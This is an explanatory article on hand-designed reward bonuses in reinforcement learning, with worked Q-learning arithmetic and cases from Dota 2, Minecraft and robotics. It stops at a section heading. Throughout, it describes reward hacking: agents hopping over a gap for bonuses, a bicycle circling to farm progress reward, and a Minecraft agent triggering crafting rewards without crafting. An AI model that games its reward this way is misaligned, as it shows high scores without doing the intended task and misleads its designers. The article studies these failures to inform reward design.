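# Hand-designed reward bonuses for sub-skills in reinforcement learning, and how agents exploit them

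## What a sub-skill bonus is and how an agent learns from it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number (the reward) that scores the result, and over many attempts shifts towards behaviour that brings a larger total. Researchers have trained programs this way to play backgammon and Go and to control walking machines. If the designer's rule gives a reward only for finishing the task, an untrained program may act more or less at random for a very long time without receiving any reward to learn from. Designers therefore often add small rewards for steps that they believe lead to the finish, such as picking up a key or clearing a gap. Such a hand-designed reward is a *sub-skill bonus*. The reward for the task itself is the *task reward*, and *reward shaping* is the general name for adding extra rewards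 to guide learning. A program trained on the sum of the task reward and the bonuses will shift towards the behaviour that makes that sum largest, which is not always the behaviour that finishes the task.

### Agent, policy, return and value

The *agent* is the learning program, and the *environment* is everything outside it. At each step the agent is in some *state* (the situation as the program represents it), takes an *action*, and receives a *reward* and the next state. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which gives the probability of each action in every state. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, such as one play of a game level.

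What the agent maximises is the *return*, the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards usually counting for less. The *discount factor*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

With γ = 0.95, a reward of 10 received three steps from now counts as 10 × 0.95³, or about 8.57. A reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 after discounting.

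Discounting also gives the agent a reason to hurry. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) pose a puzzle about a robot that gets a reward of 1 for escaping a maze and 0 at all other times, without discounting. After much training, the robot is no better at escaping than before. This is probably because an escape after ten thousand steps brings the same return as an escape after ten, so once the robot gets out at all, it gains nothing by escaping sooner.

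The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onwards under a given policy. Value therefore reflects distant rewards even in states that give no reward themselves.

For example, a small game level has a key, a gap and a door. The key lies near the start and opens the door. The agent has to jump the gap, and it reaches the door three steps after the jump. Entering the door ends the episode and gives a reward of 10, the only task reward. From the far side, the agent can also step back over the gap in one step with no penalty, which is odd for a gap it had to jump but keeps the arithmetic simple. The discount factor is 0.95, so at the moment of the jump the door is worth the 8.57 calculated above. The designer doubts that an untrained agent will ever reach the door by chance, and so adds a bonus for picking up the key and another for each forward jump, regardless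 of how many jumps the agent has already made.

### The total reward and the four kinds of bonus

At every step the environment adds up one sum:

total reward = task reward + w₁ × bonus₁ + w₂ × bonus₂ + …

Each sub-skill has its own term. The designer picks the weights w, usually by trying some values, watching the agent and adjusting. Sutton and Barto describe reward design in practice as an informal search of this kind.

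Bonuses differ in what triggers them. An agent receives an *event* bonus when something happens, such as grabbing the key or landing a jump. It receives a *progress* bonus for distance gained, such as a little for every metre closer to the door. It receives a *state* bonus on every step while a condition holds, such as having the key in hand. *Penalties* are negative rewards, such as for bumping into a wall or for each step that passes. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* has examples of all four, although there they mostly make up the task reward itself. A recycling robot gets 1 for each can it collects, a robot learning to walk gets a reward on each step in proportion to its forward motion, and a cart balancing a pole gets 1 for every step on which the pole stays up. A robot in a maze loses 1 for every step before it escapes, and a robot arm loses a little for jerky movement.

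How an agent can raise its total reward depends on what triggers the bonus. With an event bonus, it can make the event happen more often, and with a state bonus, it can make the condition last longer. With a progress bonus, its options depend largely on whether the rule subtracts reward for lost progress or only adds reward for gains. Time penalties work like state bonuses with the sign reversed. In a task that never ends, adding the same constant to every reward shifts the value of every state equally, so it doesn't change the agent's choices. But in a task with episodes, a positive constant on every step gives the agent a reason to prolong the episode, and a negative one gives it a reason to finish.

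Two other kinds of added reward resemble sub-skill bonuses. A *novelty bonus* rewards the agent for reaching situations it has rarely met. It assumes nothing about which skills the task needs, and it shrinks as the agent gains experience, whereas the jump bonus in the level is as large for the thousandth jump as for the first. Novelty bonuses therefore belong to a wider class that Sutton and Barto mention, rewards that depend on the learning process itself.

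The other is a *reward model* learned from human judgements. People look at two short stretches of behaviour and pick the better one, and software then fits a reward function under which the preferred stretches tend to have the larger total reward. Nobody chooses a reward for a particular sub-skill such as jumping, but the result can still resemble a hand-designed bonus. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) points out that people often prefer a stretch of behaviour because of where it leads, and that the usual fitting method counts this expected benefit as reward received immediately. The paper proves that in the limiting case where people judge by anticipated return, compare single moves from the same state, and supply unlimited data, the learned reward equals the value function up to a constant. A state then earns reward for leading towards the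 goal. The paper also notes that designers who write rewards by hand commonly reward means as well as ends on purpose, because it makes learning faster.

### One update, step by step

Q-learning, an algorithm that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, shows most plainly what becomes of a bonus. The agent keeps a table of estimates. The entry Q(s, a) is its current guess at the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as it can afterwards. After every step it corrects one entry:

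new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [R + γ × (best Q in the next state) − old Q(s, a)]

R is the reward just received, and α is the step size, a small number that sets how far the estimate moves.

Suppose the weighted jump bonus is 0.5, α is 0.1, and every entry in the table is 0. The agent has the key and jumps from the near edge of the gap. It has not entered the door, so the task reward is 0. The environment's code then detects the forward jump and adds 0.5. The total reward R is 0.5, and the entry for jumping from the edge becomes 0 + 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.95 × 0 − 0) = 0.05. The entries for all other actions at the edge are still 0, so from now on the agent will lean towards jumping there.

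If jumping were the task itself in a different game, and each jump gave a reward of 0.5, every number in the calculation would be the same, and so would the new entry. A task reward and a bonus differ only in the designer's intentions and in the few lines of code that compute R. That code adds them together before the learning algorithm receives R, and no later step separates them.

More training does not separate the bonus from the door's reward either. Once the agent has learned the way to the door, the best entry on the far side of the gap is 10 × 0.95² = 9.025, and the entry for jumping settles at 0.5 + 0.95 × 9.025, or about 9.07. Of this, 8.57 comes from the door and 0.5 from the bonus, but the table holds only the total, which the agent uses to choose between actions. A bonus of this size does no harm, but the agent would weigh a larger bonus, or an easy way to collect this one again,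 in the same way as the door's reward.

This applies beyond Q-learning. Methods that adjust the policy directly also learn from returns, which are sums of the same R. In Sutton and Barto's framework, states and actions can have any structure, but the reward is always a single number. Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward outside the agent, as part of what defines its task, and allow that the agent may know exactly how that computation works. An agent with this knowledge would still be maximising the total.

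### Where the word "shaping" comes from

The term "shaping" comes from animal training. *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep* (Fernandez, 2020) gives the usual definition, the differential reinforcement of successive approximations to a target response, and traces the first use of the word to B. F. Skinner. He used it in *How to Teach Animals*, an article for lay readers, which claimed that the new laboratory techniques got more remarkable results than professional trainers did, with much less effort. According to *A day of great illumination* (Peterson, 2004), Skinner had first shaped a response by hand in 1943, before the word was in use, on the top floor of a flour mill in Minneapolis. He and his colleagues wanted a pigeon to bowl by swiping a wooden ball with its beak. As Sutton and Barto retell it, they waited a long time for a swipe to reward but saw none, so they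 began to reward anything that faintly resembled one, at first perhaps only a look at the ball, and then only closer and closer approximations. Within minutes the pigeon was knocking the ball off the walls of the box.

An animal will learn to press a lever sooner if its trainer feeds it as it nears the lever than if the trainer waits for the first accidental press. *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Laud, 2004) applies this idea to programs. A designer can speed up a program's learning by adding artificial rewards to the task's own.

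A sub-skill bonus in a program normally stays in force from the first episode to the last, whereas Skinner's trainer keeps raising the requirement. Once the pigeon swipes at the ball, looking at it is no longer rewarded. Fernandez did the same with Fauna, a sheep that avoided people. Fauna had to move towards the trainer, then stand within three metres, then within one and a half, and so on until she let the trainer brush her, which she did in 29 of the last 30 trials. While the requirement switched back and forth between the two distances, she typically came only as near as that trial required. This did no lasting harm because the trainer soon moved on to rewarding something else. Sutton and Barto recommend shaping in Skinner's sense, where the designer starts with a reward that the untrained agent can get and gradually changes it into the reward for the real task. They note that the later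 mathematical work on reward shaping uses the word somewhat differently, for the problem of changing the reward without changing which policies are best.

### The textbook warning, and what counts as reward hacking

Sutton and Barto are much more wary of permanent rewards for subgoals. They write that a chess program should be rewarded for winning, not for taking pieces or controlling the centre, because it might otherwise find a way to take pieces even at the cost of losing the game. In their view, the designer uses the reward to communicate what the agent should achieve, "not how you want it achieved". Near the end of the book, they warn that designers who add subgoal rewards because the task reward is sparse may end up with an agent that never reaches the overall goal. They advise putting knowledge about how to reach the goal into the agent's starting policy or its initial value estimates,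 which later experience can correct.

The chess case is an illustration, not an experiment, and the same book gives a reason not to rule out bonuses altogether. Sutton and Barto report that an agent with limited time, computing power and information sometimes gets closer to the designer's goal by pursuing a different goal than by pursuing the designer's goal directly. Their example is taste. Animals cannot measure the nutritional value of most foods, but evolution gave them a liking for certain tastes. This works tolerably well, though it can harm them in environments unlike those their ancestors lived in. A bonus that differs from the task reward is therefore a problem only when the difference leads the agent away from the task.

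This outcome, in which the agent gets high reward without doing the intended task, is called *reward hacking*. It differs from goal misgeneralisation, where the reward in training was right but the agent competently pursues a different goal in a new setting.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) compares a proxy reward, which the agent trains on, with the true reward. In the level, the proxy is the total with bonuses and the true reward is the door's 10. The paper calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. This definition is very strict. Across all policies, including those that choose partly at random, a proxy meets it only if one of the two rewards is constant or if both rank all policies the same way. Potential-based shaping, which rewards changes in a score attached to each state, meets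 the second condition. Almost every sub-skill bonus is hackable by this definition, but that means only that some change of policy would raise the proxy return and lower the true return. Training may never make that change.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. A policy optimised for the proxy is reward hacking if it earns less true reward than the base policy. This definition covers both hand-written and learned proxies and gives a checkable threshold. If the base policy gets through the door in four episodes out of ten, an agent that hops back and forth over the gap and never enters the door is reward hacking. An agent that makes two needless hops for the bonus but then enters the door nine times out of ten is not, because it does better than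 the base policy.

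## How bonuses speed up learning

A sub-skill bonus helps an agent with *exploration*, which is finding some reward to learn from, and *credit assignment*, which is working out which of its actions led to that reward. Both are harder when rewards are *sparse*, arriving rarely and often only at the end of an episode, than when they are *dense*, arriving at many of the steps.

### The odds of finding the door by luck

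Suppose the level with the key, the gap and the door takes three skills in a row, and an untrained agent manages each by luck once in 100 tries. Any failure ends the episode. If only the door gives a reward, the agent must succeed at all three in the same episode, and the chance of that is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. It will need a million episodes on average to get its first reward, and there is a 37 per cent chance that it will still have had none after a million.

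With bonuses for the key and the jump, the agent gets its first key after about 100 episodes. If it takes the key every time from then on, it can attempt the jump in every later episode, and it crosses the gap after about 100 more. Getting through the door takes another 100 or so, for a total of about 300. If there are n skills and each succeeds with probability p, the agent needs about n/p episodes with bonuses and 1/pⁿ without them. A fourth skill would add 100 episodes to the total with bonuses, but multiply the total without them by 100.

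The figure of 300 episodes rests on assumptions that no real system meets exactly, and some of them matter much more than others. Learning a skill from a single success is unrealistic, but if each skill took twenty successes, the total would still be only about 6,000 episodes. If the agent succeeded at a learned skill nine times in ten instead of always, the total would rise from 300 to about 335. The assumption that a failure ends the episode matters far more. If the agent could keep the key after a missed jump and try again, random play would get it through the door in about 300 tries with no bonus. So bonuses save the most experience in tasks where a mistake undoes earlier progress.

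The agent also has to be able to earn the bonus by chance before it can learn from it. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya et al., 2022) gives an example from the building game Minecraft. To collect one log, a player already facing a tree has to hold down the attack button for 60 actions in a row. An agent that presses the button at random half the time will do this with probability (1/2)⁶⁰, or about once in 10¹⁸ attempts, so a bonus for collecting a log doesn't help it learn.

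### Which action earned the reward

Without bonuses, an agent can reach the door several times before its value estimate for the jump changes. Suppose every entry in the level's Q-learning table starts at 0, with a step size of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.95. The first time the agent enters the door, only the entry for the last step changes, from 0 to 1. On the second successful run, the entry for the step before it rises to 0.1 × 0.95 × 1 = 0.095. The third run changes the entry one step further back, and the fourth raises the entry for the jump to about 0.0009. With the bonus of 0.5, the entry for the jump rises to 0.05 the first time the agent jumps.

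Many algorithms pass credit back faster by learning from the return of a whole stretch of play. But they credit every action in that stretch, useful or not, and need many episodes to average out the misplaced credit. This hardly matters with three steps between the jump and the door, but in some games thousands of decisions separate a mistake from the defeat it causes.

### How much experience a good hint can save

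The calculation for the level assumes perfect bonuses. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2022) examines how much imperfect ones help. A general-purpose exploration method has no information about where the reward is, so in the worst case it has to visit every state at least once. A designer who knows roughly where the reward is can spare the agent part of that search.

In this model, the designer supplies a guess Ṽ(s) at the value of each state s under the best policy. The guess can be wrong, but for some number β of at least 1, the true best value V*(s) must never exceed β × Ṽ(s). This is only an upper limit on V*(s), so a guess that is far too high everywhere also satisfies it but rules nothing out.

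Gupta and colleagues' algorithm, UCBVI-Shaped, modifies an existing method that gives each action a novelty bonus inversely proportional to the square root of the number of times the agent has tried it. UCBVI-Shaped scales this bonus by the guess, so that the agent spends less effort on states that look poor, and caps the estimated value of each state at β × Ṽ(s).

The cap lets the agent skip whole regions. Suppose the best route from a fork has a value of 0.8, and the designer's guess for the left-hand corridor is 0.3. With β = 1.5, the corridor can be worth at most 0.45, so after enough visits to its entrance the agent stops going there and never searches the rooms behind it. With β = 3, the limit is 0.9, which is above 0.8, so the agent has to search those rooms to learn that the route is worse.

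Gupta and colleagues measure the cost of learning as *regret*, the reward that the agent forgoes over T episodes compared with the best policy. Leaving out logarithms, the main term of their bound is

H × β × Ṽmax × √(S × A × T)

where H is the length of an episode, Ṽmax the highest guess, A the number of actions and S the number of states that the guess fails to rule out. Ordinary exploration has all the states in place of S, and H² in place of H × β × Ṽmax. A further term, for the visits that the agent needs in order to rule regions out, grows only with the logarithm of T. Dividing the main term by T gives the average loss per episode, and from this it follows that the number of episodes needed to reach a given average loss is proportional to S. A hint that rules out half a maze halves that number. The number also grows with the square of β, so doubling β while keeping the same guesses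 quadruples it, even before counting the corridors that the agent can no longer skip.

These are upper bounds, but tests in small mazes showed the same pattern. The hints helped most in a maze where the agent started in the middle and half of the corridors led away from the goal. They helped less in a single corridor, where even an agent without hints had only one way to go. Setting β to 1.2 or 1.5 gave similar results. Very large values slowed learning badly in the corridors, though poor hints did less harm in an open grid.

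This doesn't amount to a guarantee for the jump bonus, for two reasons. Gupta and colleagues made their guesses by distorting the true best values, which a designer facing a new task doesn't have. Their hints also fade as the agent gains experience, while the jump bonus doesn't, so the theorem doesn't show that an agent trained on that bonus ends up with the best policy. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also studies rewards that speed up learning, including a scheme in which a teacher revises the rewards as the learner's policy changes. In the basic version, too, the teacher already knows the best policy.

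### OpenAI Five

For very large tasks, designers have had to rely on their own judgement of what helps. Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five heroes each try to destroy the main building of the other's base, called the ancient. A game lasts about 45 minutes, in which a program makes about 20,000 decisions. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe OpenAI Five, which beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. It learned by playing against copies of itself. Its designers wanted it to win, but they also rewarded events that human players generally consider good. The main weights were:

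| Event | Weight | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | whole team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | whole team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | whole team |
| Taking all of the ancient's health | 5 | whole team |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | one hero |
| Gaining one point of experience | 0.002 | one hero |
| Recovering from no health to full health | 2 | one hero |
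| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | one hero |
| Dying | −1 | one hero |

The designers penalized killing an enemy because a kill also brings so much gold and experience that they wanted to reduce the total reward for it. They chose the weights once, at the start of the project, using team members' knowledge of the game rather than the usual trial and error, and made only minor changes later.

Berner and colleagues also subtracted the enemy heroes' average reward from each hero's reward, so that one team's gain was the other's loss. Otherwise, both teams could in principle have raised their totals by gathering gold without fighting each other. They multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play, because heroes grow so powerful that late-game rewards would otherwise have swamped early ones. After 30 minutes, destroying a barracks is worth 6 ×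 0.6³, or about 1.3, while winning is still worth 5. Each hero received a mixture of its own reward and its team's average. A small share of the average worked best early in training, because each hero then learned more clearly from its own actions, and the designers increased the share later.

To test whether OpenAI Five needed the bonuses, Berner and colleagues ran a small experiment in which they trained a version only on winning and losing. It reached a TrueSkill rating of 155, compared with about 100 for a hand-written program and 254 for the agent that beat the champions. On this scale, random play scores 0, and a gap of 8.3 points means that the better side wins about 80 per cent of games. The version without bonuses needed far more games than the one with them to reach a given level, and it still played the opening poorly. It also had a planning horizon of an hour instead of three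 minutes, so the comparison doesn't quite isolate the effect of the bonuses.

The Dota 2 agent played against itself. Every finished game has a winner, so even an untrained agent receives the reward for winning in half of its games. It can't go a million episodes without a reward, as an agent could in the level. The bonuses therefore probably helped more with credit assignment (working out which actions led to winning or losing) than with finding a reward.

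Training on total reward can also miss changes that would help an agent win more often. While investigating a fault, a team member found that setting 128 of the network's parameters to zero made it win about 55 per cent of games against the unaltered version. Berner and colleagues believe that training had missed this change because it left the total reward about the same.

When the agent got stuck, the designers sometimes added a penalty and sometimes changed the game. At one stage all five heroes moved together along a single lane, which brought more reward in the short term but gave up the resources elsewhere. The designers assigned heroes to lanes and subtracted 0.15 from the reward for every second a hero spent in the wrong one, although a later test showed that this had helped little. They changed the game to deal with Roshan, a powerful monster that early agents always lost to and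 learned to avoid for good. In training games they set Roshan's health at random between zero and full so that weak agents could sometimes kill it, which raised p in the earlier arithmetic without adding a reward.

### Paying for items in Minecraft

Minecraft has no opponent whose mistakes could let the agent win. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI gave their agent, VPT, ten minutes in a new world to make a diamond pickaxe, a task that usually takes a skilled human more than twenty minutes. VPT had to use a mouse and keyboard, at 20 actions a second.

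To set the rewards, they worked backwards from the pickaxe. It takes three diamonds and two sticks, mining diamonds takes an iron pickaxe, and so on down to the first log. They then rewarded each item only up to the quantity that a human player might gather on the way:

| Group | Items and the quantity rewarded | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wood and stone | 8 logs, 20 planks, 16 sticks, 11 cobblestones, 1 crafting table, 1 wooden pickaxe, 1 stone pickaxe, 1 furnace | 1 for the full quantity of each |
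| Coal | 5 coal, 16 torches | 2 for the full quantity of each |
| Iron | 3 iron ore, 3 iron ingots, 1 iron pickaxe | 4 for the full quantity of each |
| Diamond | diamonds and diamond pickaxes, without limit | 8/3 per diamond, 8 per pickaxe |

An agent earns no reward for logs beyond the eighth. Twenty planks together earn as much as one crafting table, so the agent has no reason to make planks instead of building the table. The capped rewards add up to 24, and the agent can earn more only by finding diamonds. Baker and colleagues left the rewards for diamonds and diamond pickaxes uncapped so that the agent would continue after its first success.

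Even with fifteen kinds of item on the list, the paper calls the reward sparse, since human players often take more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond after making an iron pickaxe. It also calls the reward deceptive in places, because the quickest way to get one item can make the next harder to get. For example, the quickest way to collect cobblestone is to dig straight down and leave the crafting table behind, but the agent needs that table to make a stone pickaxe, the next item.

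An agent that started from random behaviour earned almost no reward. It sometimes got sticks by breaking leaves, but it never learned to collect logs reliably, which is consistent with the odds of one in 10¹⁸. The agents that did better had first learned to imitate people. Baker and colleagues recorded about 2,000 hours of play with the players' keystrokes and trained a network to infer the keystrokes from the video. They then used the network to label about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the internet. An agent that imitated these videos and then trained on the rewards earned a reward of about 13. It learned every step up to mining iron ore and building furnaces, but it didn't learn to smelt the ore.

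Another round of imitation on videos of the opening minutes of games raised the reward after training to 25. This agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80 per cent of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20 per cent and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 per cent. Human players with the same goal managed 57, 15 and 12 per cent. The agent also needed a penalty for drifting from the policy it had learned by imitation. Without the penalty, it got no further than logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, probably because it forgot the later steps while practising the earlier ones.

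The experiment shows that the bonuses were of little use without pretraining. It doesn't show how much the bonuses added to pretraining, because Baker and colleagues report no run with pretraining and a reward for the diamond pickaxe alone. But the pretrained agent had never even smelted iron by itself, so it would almost certainly never have earned that reward.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) adds that the agent learned to trigger the reward for crafting items without making them, and that the researchers suspected this was the main reason training straight from the first imitation stage failed. In 2022, Baker and colleagues had instead attributed the failure to the agent smelting iron too rarely for training to build on. The two accounts may describe different runs, because the 2026 account says the agent failed before it could make a pickaxe, while in the run Baker and colleagues published it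 got as far as iron ore.

### Minecraft agents in 2025 and 2026

Newer agents have changed the source of experience more than the rewards. According to *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026), existing Minecraft agents depend on expert demonstrations, hand-designed rewards or both. Dreamer 3 needs only 1,400 hours of play, but it uses simplified controls and a hand-designed reward. Pan-4B learns from 500,000 hours of internet video and still needs 2,000 hours of recorded expert actions. The paper's own agent follows a plan produced by a video model and gets further along it by learning from what it has managed so far.

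*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, which learns to get diamonds without playing the game during training. It first learns to predict how the game responds to actions, then learns from a fixed set of recordings to predict the reward for each task, and finally practises inside its own predictions. A penalty keeps its policy close to the behaviour in the recordings, much as in VPT. During this practice the algorithm uses only whether a result was better or worse than expected, not by how much, so that tasks with large rewards do not dominate training.

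Other recent work trains on many separate Minecraft tasks. *GROW* (2026) reports an agent that completes 68.4 per cent of menu tasks such as crafting and smelting, compared with 39.1 per cent for the best earlier agent. It takes 248 steps on average for these tasks, whereas Hafner and colleagues report that getting a diamond takes more than 20,000 actions. A shorter task requires fewer skills in a row, so an agent is more likely to complete it without bonuses along the way. *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also trains on many tasks after large-scale pretraining, but still lists sparse rewards as one of the game's difficulties.

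### Stage tests for robots

Writing a dense reward for a robot by hand can take a lot of work. In ManiSkill, a collection of simulated tasks for robot arms, the reward for opening a cabinet door takes more than 100 lines of code. It depends on the distance from the hand to the handle, the angle of the grip, the speed of the door and how far the door has opened, among other things. It has more than 20 settings to tune, and its designers spent over a month on it.

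A *stage indicator* is a much simpler yes-or-no test of whether the robot has reached a certain stage. Opening the cabinet has three stages: the robot has grasped the handle, the door has opened past 90 per cent of its range, and the door has come to rest. The designer needs only about seven lines of code, because the task's own test for success already covers most of this. Passing a later test also counts as passing the earlier ones, so a robot that lets go of the handle once the door is open doesn't return to the beginning.

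With these tests alone, the reward still doesn't change for long stretches, but a learned score can provide feedback during them. For each stage, a small network learns to distinguish attempts that got past the stage from those that didn't, and scores new situations accordingly. The total reward is the stage number plus this score, which stays within a narrow range. If the range were −0.3 to +0.3, the highest possible reward in stage 1 would be 1.3 and the lowest in stage 2 would be 1.7, so at any given moment a robot earns more in the later stage than it could in the earlier one.

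In a pick-and-place task, rewards learned this way from 74 objects were good enough to train new robot policies on about 1,600 other objects. Rewards learned without the stage tests failed on the new objects, even though the robots had done about equally well on the original ones. But the method replaces most of the tuning with extra training on related tasks, and in this case it also used 100 recorded demonstrations.

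### When a reward at the end is enough

Pretraining and demonstrations reduce the need for bonuses because they raise the chance of success at each skill. Whether they make bonuses unnecessary depends on how reliable each skill becomes and how many skills the task takes in a row. If an agent manages each of three skills half the time, it completes the chain about once in eight tries. Using bonuses to learn the skills one by one takes about six, which saves few tries. With fifteen skills, the number of kinds of item on VPT's list, the same agent would need about 33,000 tries without bonuses and about 30 with them. If it managed each skill 95 per cent of the time, it would get through all fifteen on about every second try without bonuses.

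Sometimes a task has an easy solution that the designer didn't think of. In ManiSkill, for example, a robot can open a single-door cabinet by kicking the side of the door, and it learns this readily from a reward for success alone.

*ZeroHero* (2026) used demonstrations to help train a small model to play Crafter, a simplified game in the style of Minecraft. The model started from random parameters and first learned from a larger model's play, reaching 8.96 different achievements per episode. Another 50 million decisions of reinforcement learning raised this to 18.48, and by the end of training the small model collected a diamond in 29 per cent of episodes. The reward does not account for all of this gain, because the small model kept learning from the larger model's demonstrations at intervals during the reinforcement learning.

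Language-model agents, which start from extensive pretraining, now commonly receive a reward only at the end of an episode. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) describes this setup for tasks where a program can check the result, typically with a discount factor of 1. An agent that already succeeds occasionally can easily find this reward, but credit assignment remains hard because, without discounting, every action in an episode has the same return, whether it helped or not. Process rewards score the intermediate steps to try to distinguish the actions that helped from those that didn't.

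## Bonuses that can be collected again and again

In the level with the key, the gap and the door, the agent earns the jump bonus on every forward jump and can step back without penalty. After its first jump, it can walk on to the door or hop back and forth over the gap until the episode ends. The bonus size and the discount factor determine which choice gives the larger return.

### What one more hop costs

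Call the weighted jump bonus b. An agent that hops forever earns b for the first jump, nothing for stepping back, b again for the next jump, and so on. Counted from the first jump, its return is

b + γ²b + γ⁴b + … = b/(1 − γ²)

An agent that jumps once and then walks to the door gets b + 10γ³. Hopping brings more when

b > 10γ(1 − γ²)

With γ = 0.95, the right-hand side is 0.93. The bonus of 0.5 in the earlier examples is below that, so finishing is worth more than hopping forever, 9.07 against 5.13. Raising the bonus to 1 would reverse the order, with hopping worth 10.26 and finishing 9.57.

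The threshold is the bonus at which one extra hop gains the agent as much as it loses. From the far side of the gap, the door is worth 10γ², or 9.03. Hopping once more delays the door by two steps, which reduces its value by 9.75 per cent, or about 0.88. The agent also gets another bonus on the second of those steps, worth 0.95b. If 0.95b is more than 0.88, the agent does better by hopping. It then faces the same choice from the same place, so it keeps hopping and never reaches the door. *Fast Online Exact Solutions for Deterministic MDPs with Sparse Rewards* (2018) derives a similar result for deterministic grid worlds, where the best policy likewise collects each reward either once or forever.

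The closer the discount factor is to 1, the less return the agent loses by putting off the door. The table gives the two returns for a bonus of 0.5, and the bonus above which hopping gives the higher return.

| Discount factor | Hopping forever, b = 0.5 | Finishing after one jump, b = 0.5 | Hopping wins if b exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.63 | 7.79 | 1.71 |
| 0.95 | 5.13 | 9.07 | 0.93 |
| 0.99 | 25.13 | 10.20 | 0.20 |
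| 0.999 | 250.13 | 10.47 | 0.02 |

So at γ = 0.99, a bonus that does no harm at γ = 0.95 makes hopping worth about two and a half times as much as finishing. When γ is close to 1, the largest bonus that does no harm is roughly the task reward times the number of steps in the loop times (1 − γ). A bonus that takes ten steps to collect again can therefore be about five times as large as one that takes two.

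This is a problem for designers because long tasks need both bonuses and a high γ. At γ = 0.95, a reward 1,000 steps away is worth practically nothing. At 0.999 it keeps about 37 per cent of its value, but the largest safe jump bonus falls to a fiftieth of a point.

### Hopping until the last moment

Many training episodes end after a fixed number of steps, and some designers don't discount future rewards. The agent then gets the same reward for reaching the door at any point before the episode ends, so it can increase its total by collecting any positive bonus again, as long as it still reaches the door in time.

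Suppose the limit is 100 steps, the agent makes its first jump on step 10, and it knows how much time is left. The best policy is to keep jumping until step 96 and then walk to the door, arriving on step 99. That makes 44 jumps, worth 22 at the old bonus of 0.5, plus 10 for the door, for a total of 32. Going straight to the door would earn 10.5. A designer who only counted completed levels would miss the problem, because the agent would still get through the door every time. The only sign of trouble would be that it takes 99 steps instead of 13.

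An agent with no information about the time can't choose to leave at the last moment. If it always does the same thing in the same place, it can either leave after the first jump, for a total reward of 10.5, or hop until time runs out, collecting 46 bonuses for a total of 23. Since hopping earns more, the agent will never open the door.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

The best-known case of such a loop involves a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance the bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

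Randløv and Alstrøm wrote that the circles were "around the starting point", and Klassen quotes the passage at length in his lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016). Later papers often put the circles somewhere else. *ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021), for example, describes the bicycle as circling a goal. That doesn't fit the reward, because a bicycle that circles the goal at a constant distance never gets closer to it and so would earn nothing for riding towards it.

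Klassen reduces the problem to a row of positions with the goal at the right-hand end. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives +100, and rewards are not discounted. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step to the right. A step to the right now gives +2 and a step back gives −1, so going right and back again gives +1. Without a time limit, an agent that repeats this often enough collects more than the 100 for reaching the goal.

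A robot can collect a progress bonus while staying in place. *Walking, Rolling, and Beyond* (2025) describes a machine modelled on TARS, the slab-shaped robot in the film *Interstellar*. Its designers wanted it to roll, so they added a reward for angular velocity, or how fast it turned. When this reward outweighed the others, the robot rocked back and forth without moving forward. Adjusting the rewards was not enough to fix this, and the robot learned to roll properly only after the designers also locked its outer rotational joints at 90 degrees, which turned it into a kind of wheel without a rim.

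### The soccer story

People who tell the bicycle story often add one about robot soccer, in which a program rewarded for touching the ball learned to stay beside it and touch it as often as possible. The usual source is the 1999 paper on reward shaping by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, which attributes the case to David Andre and Astro Teller. But *Evolving Team Darwin United* (1999), Andre and Teller's own published account of their team, does not report this behaviour.

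Andre and Teller used genetic programming, which is not reinforcement learning either. In genetic programming, a computer scores a population of programs and makes new ones by changing and recombining those that score well. They thought learning soccer from final results alone was nearly impossible, so they also gave credit for simpler things. Getting near the ball could improve a player's score by at most a thousandth of a point, kicking it by at most a hundredth, and keeping it in the opponents' half by at most a tenth. A goal was worth a whole point, and a win was worth 20 points more than a draw. They chose this scale so that each item outweighed all the lesser ones put together.

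A player could not have done well on this scale by tapping the ball repeatedly. In a longer version of the paper, Andre and Teller explain that the kicking score improved when a player kicked the ball and saw it roll just out of kicking range, and that the score had a fixed best value. They seem to have written both rules with a player that stays beside the ball in mind. An earlier version of the reward may well have gone wrong as the story says, and Andre and Teller could have told colleagues about it without publishing it. The soccer case is therefore an anecdote, whereas Randløv and Alstrøm published their own account of the bicycle's circles.

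### The boat that never finished

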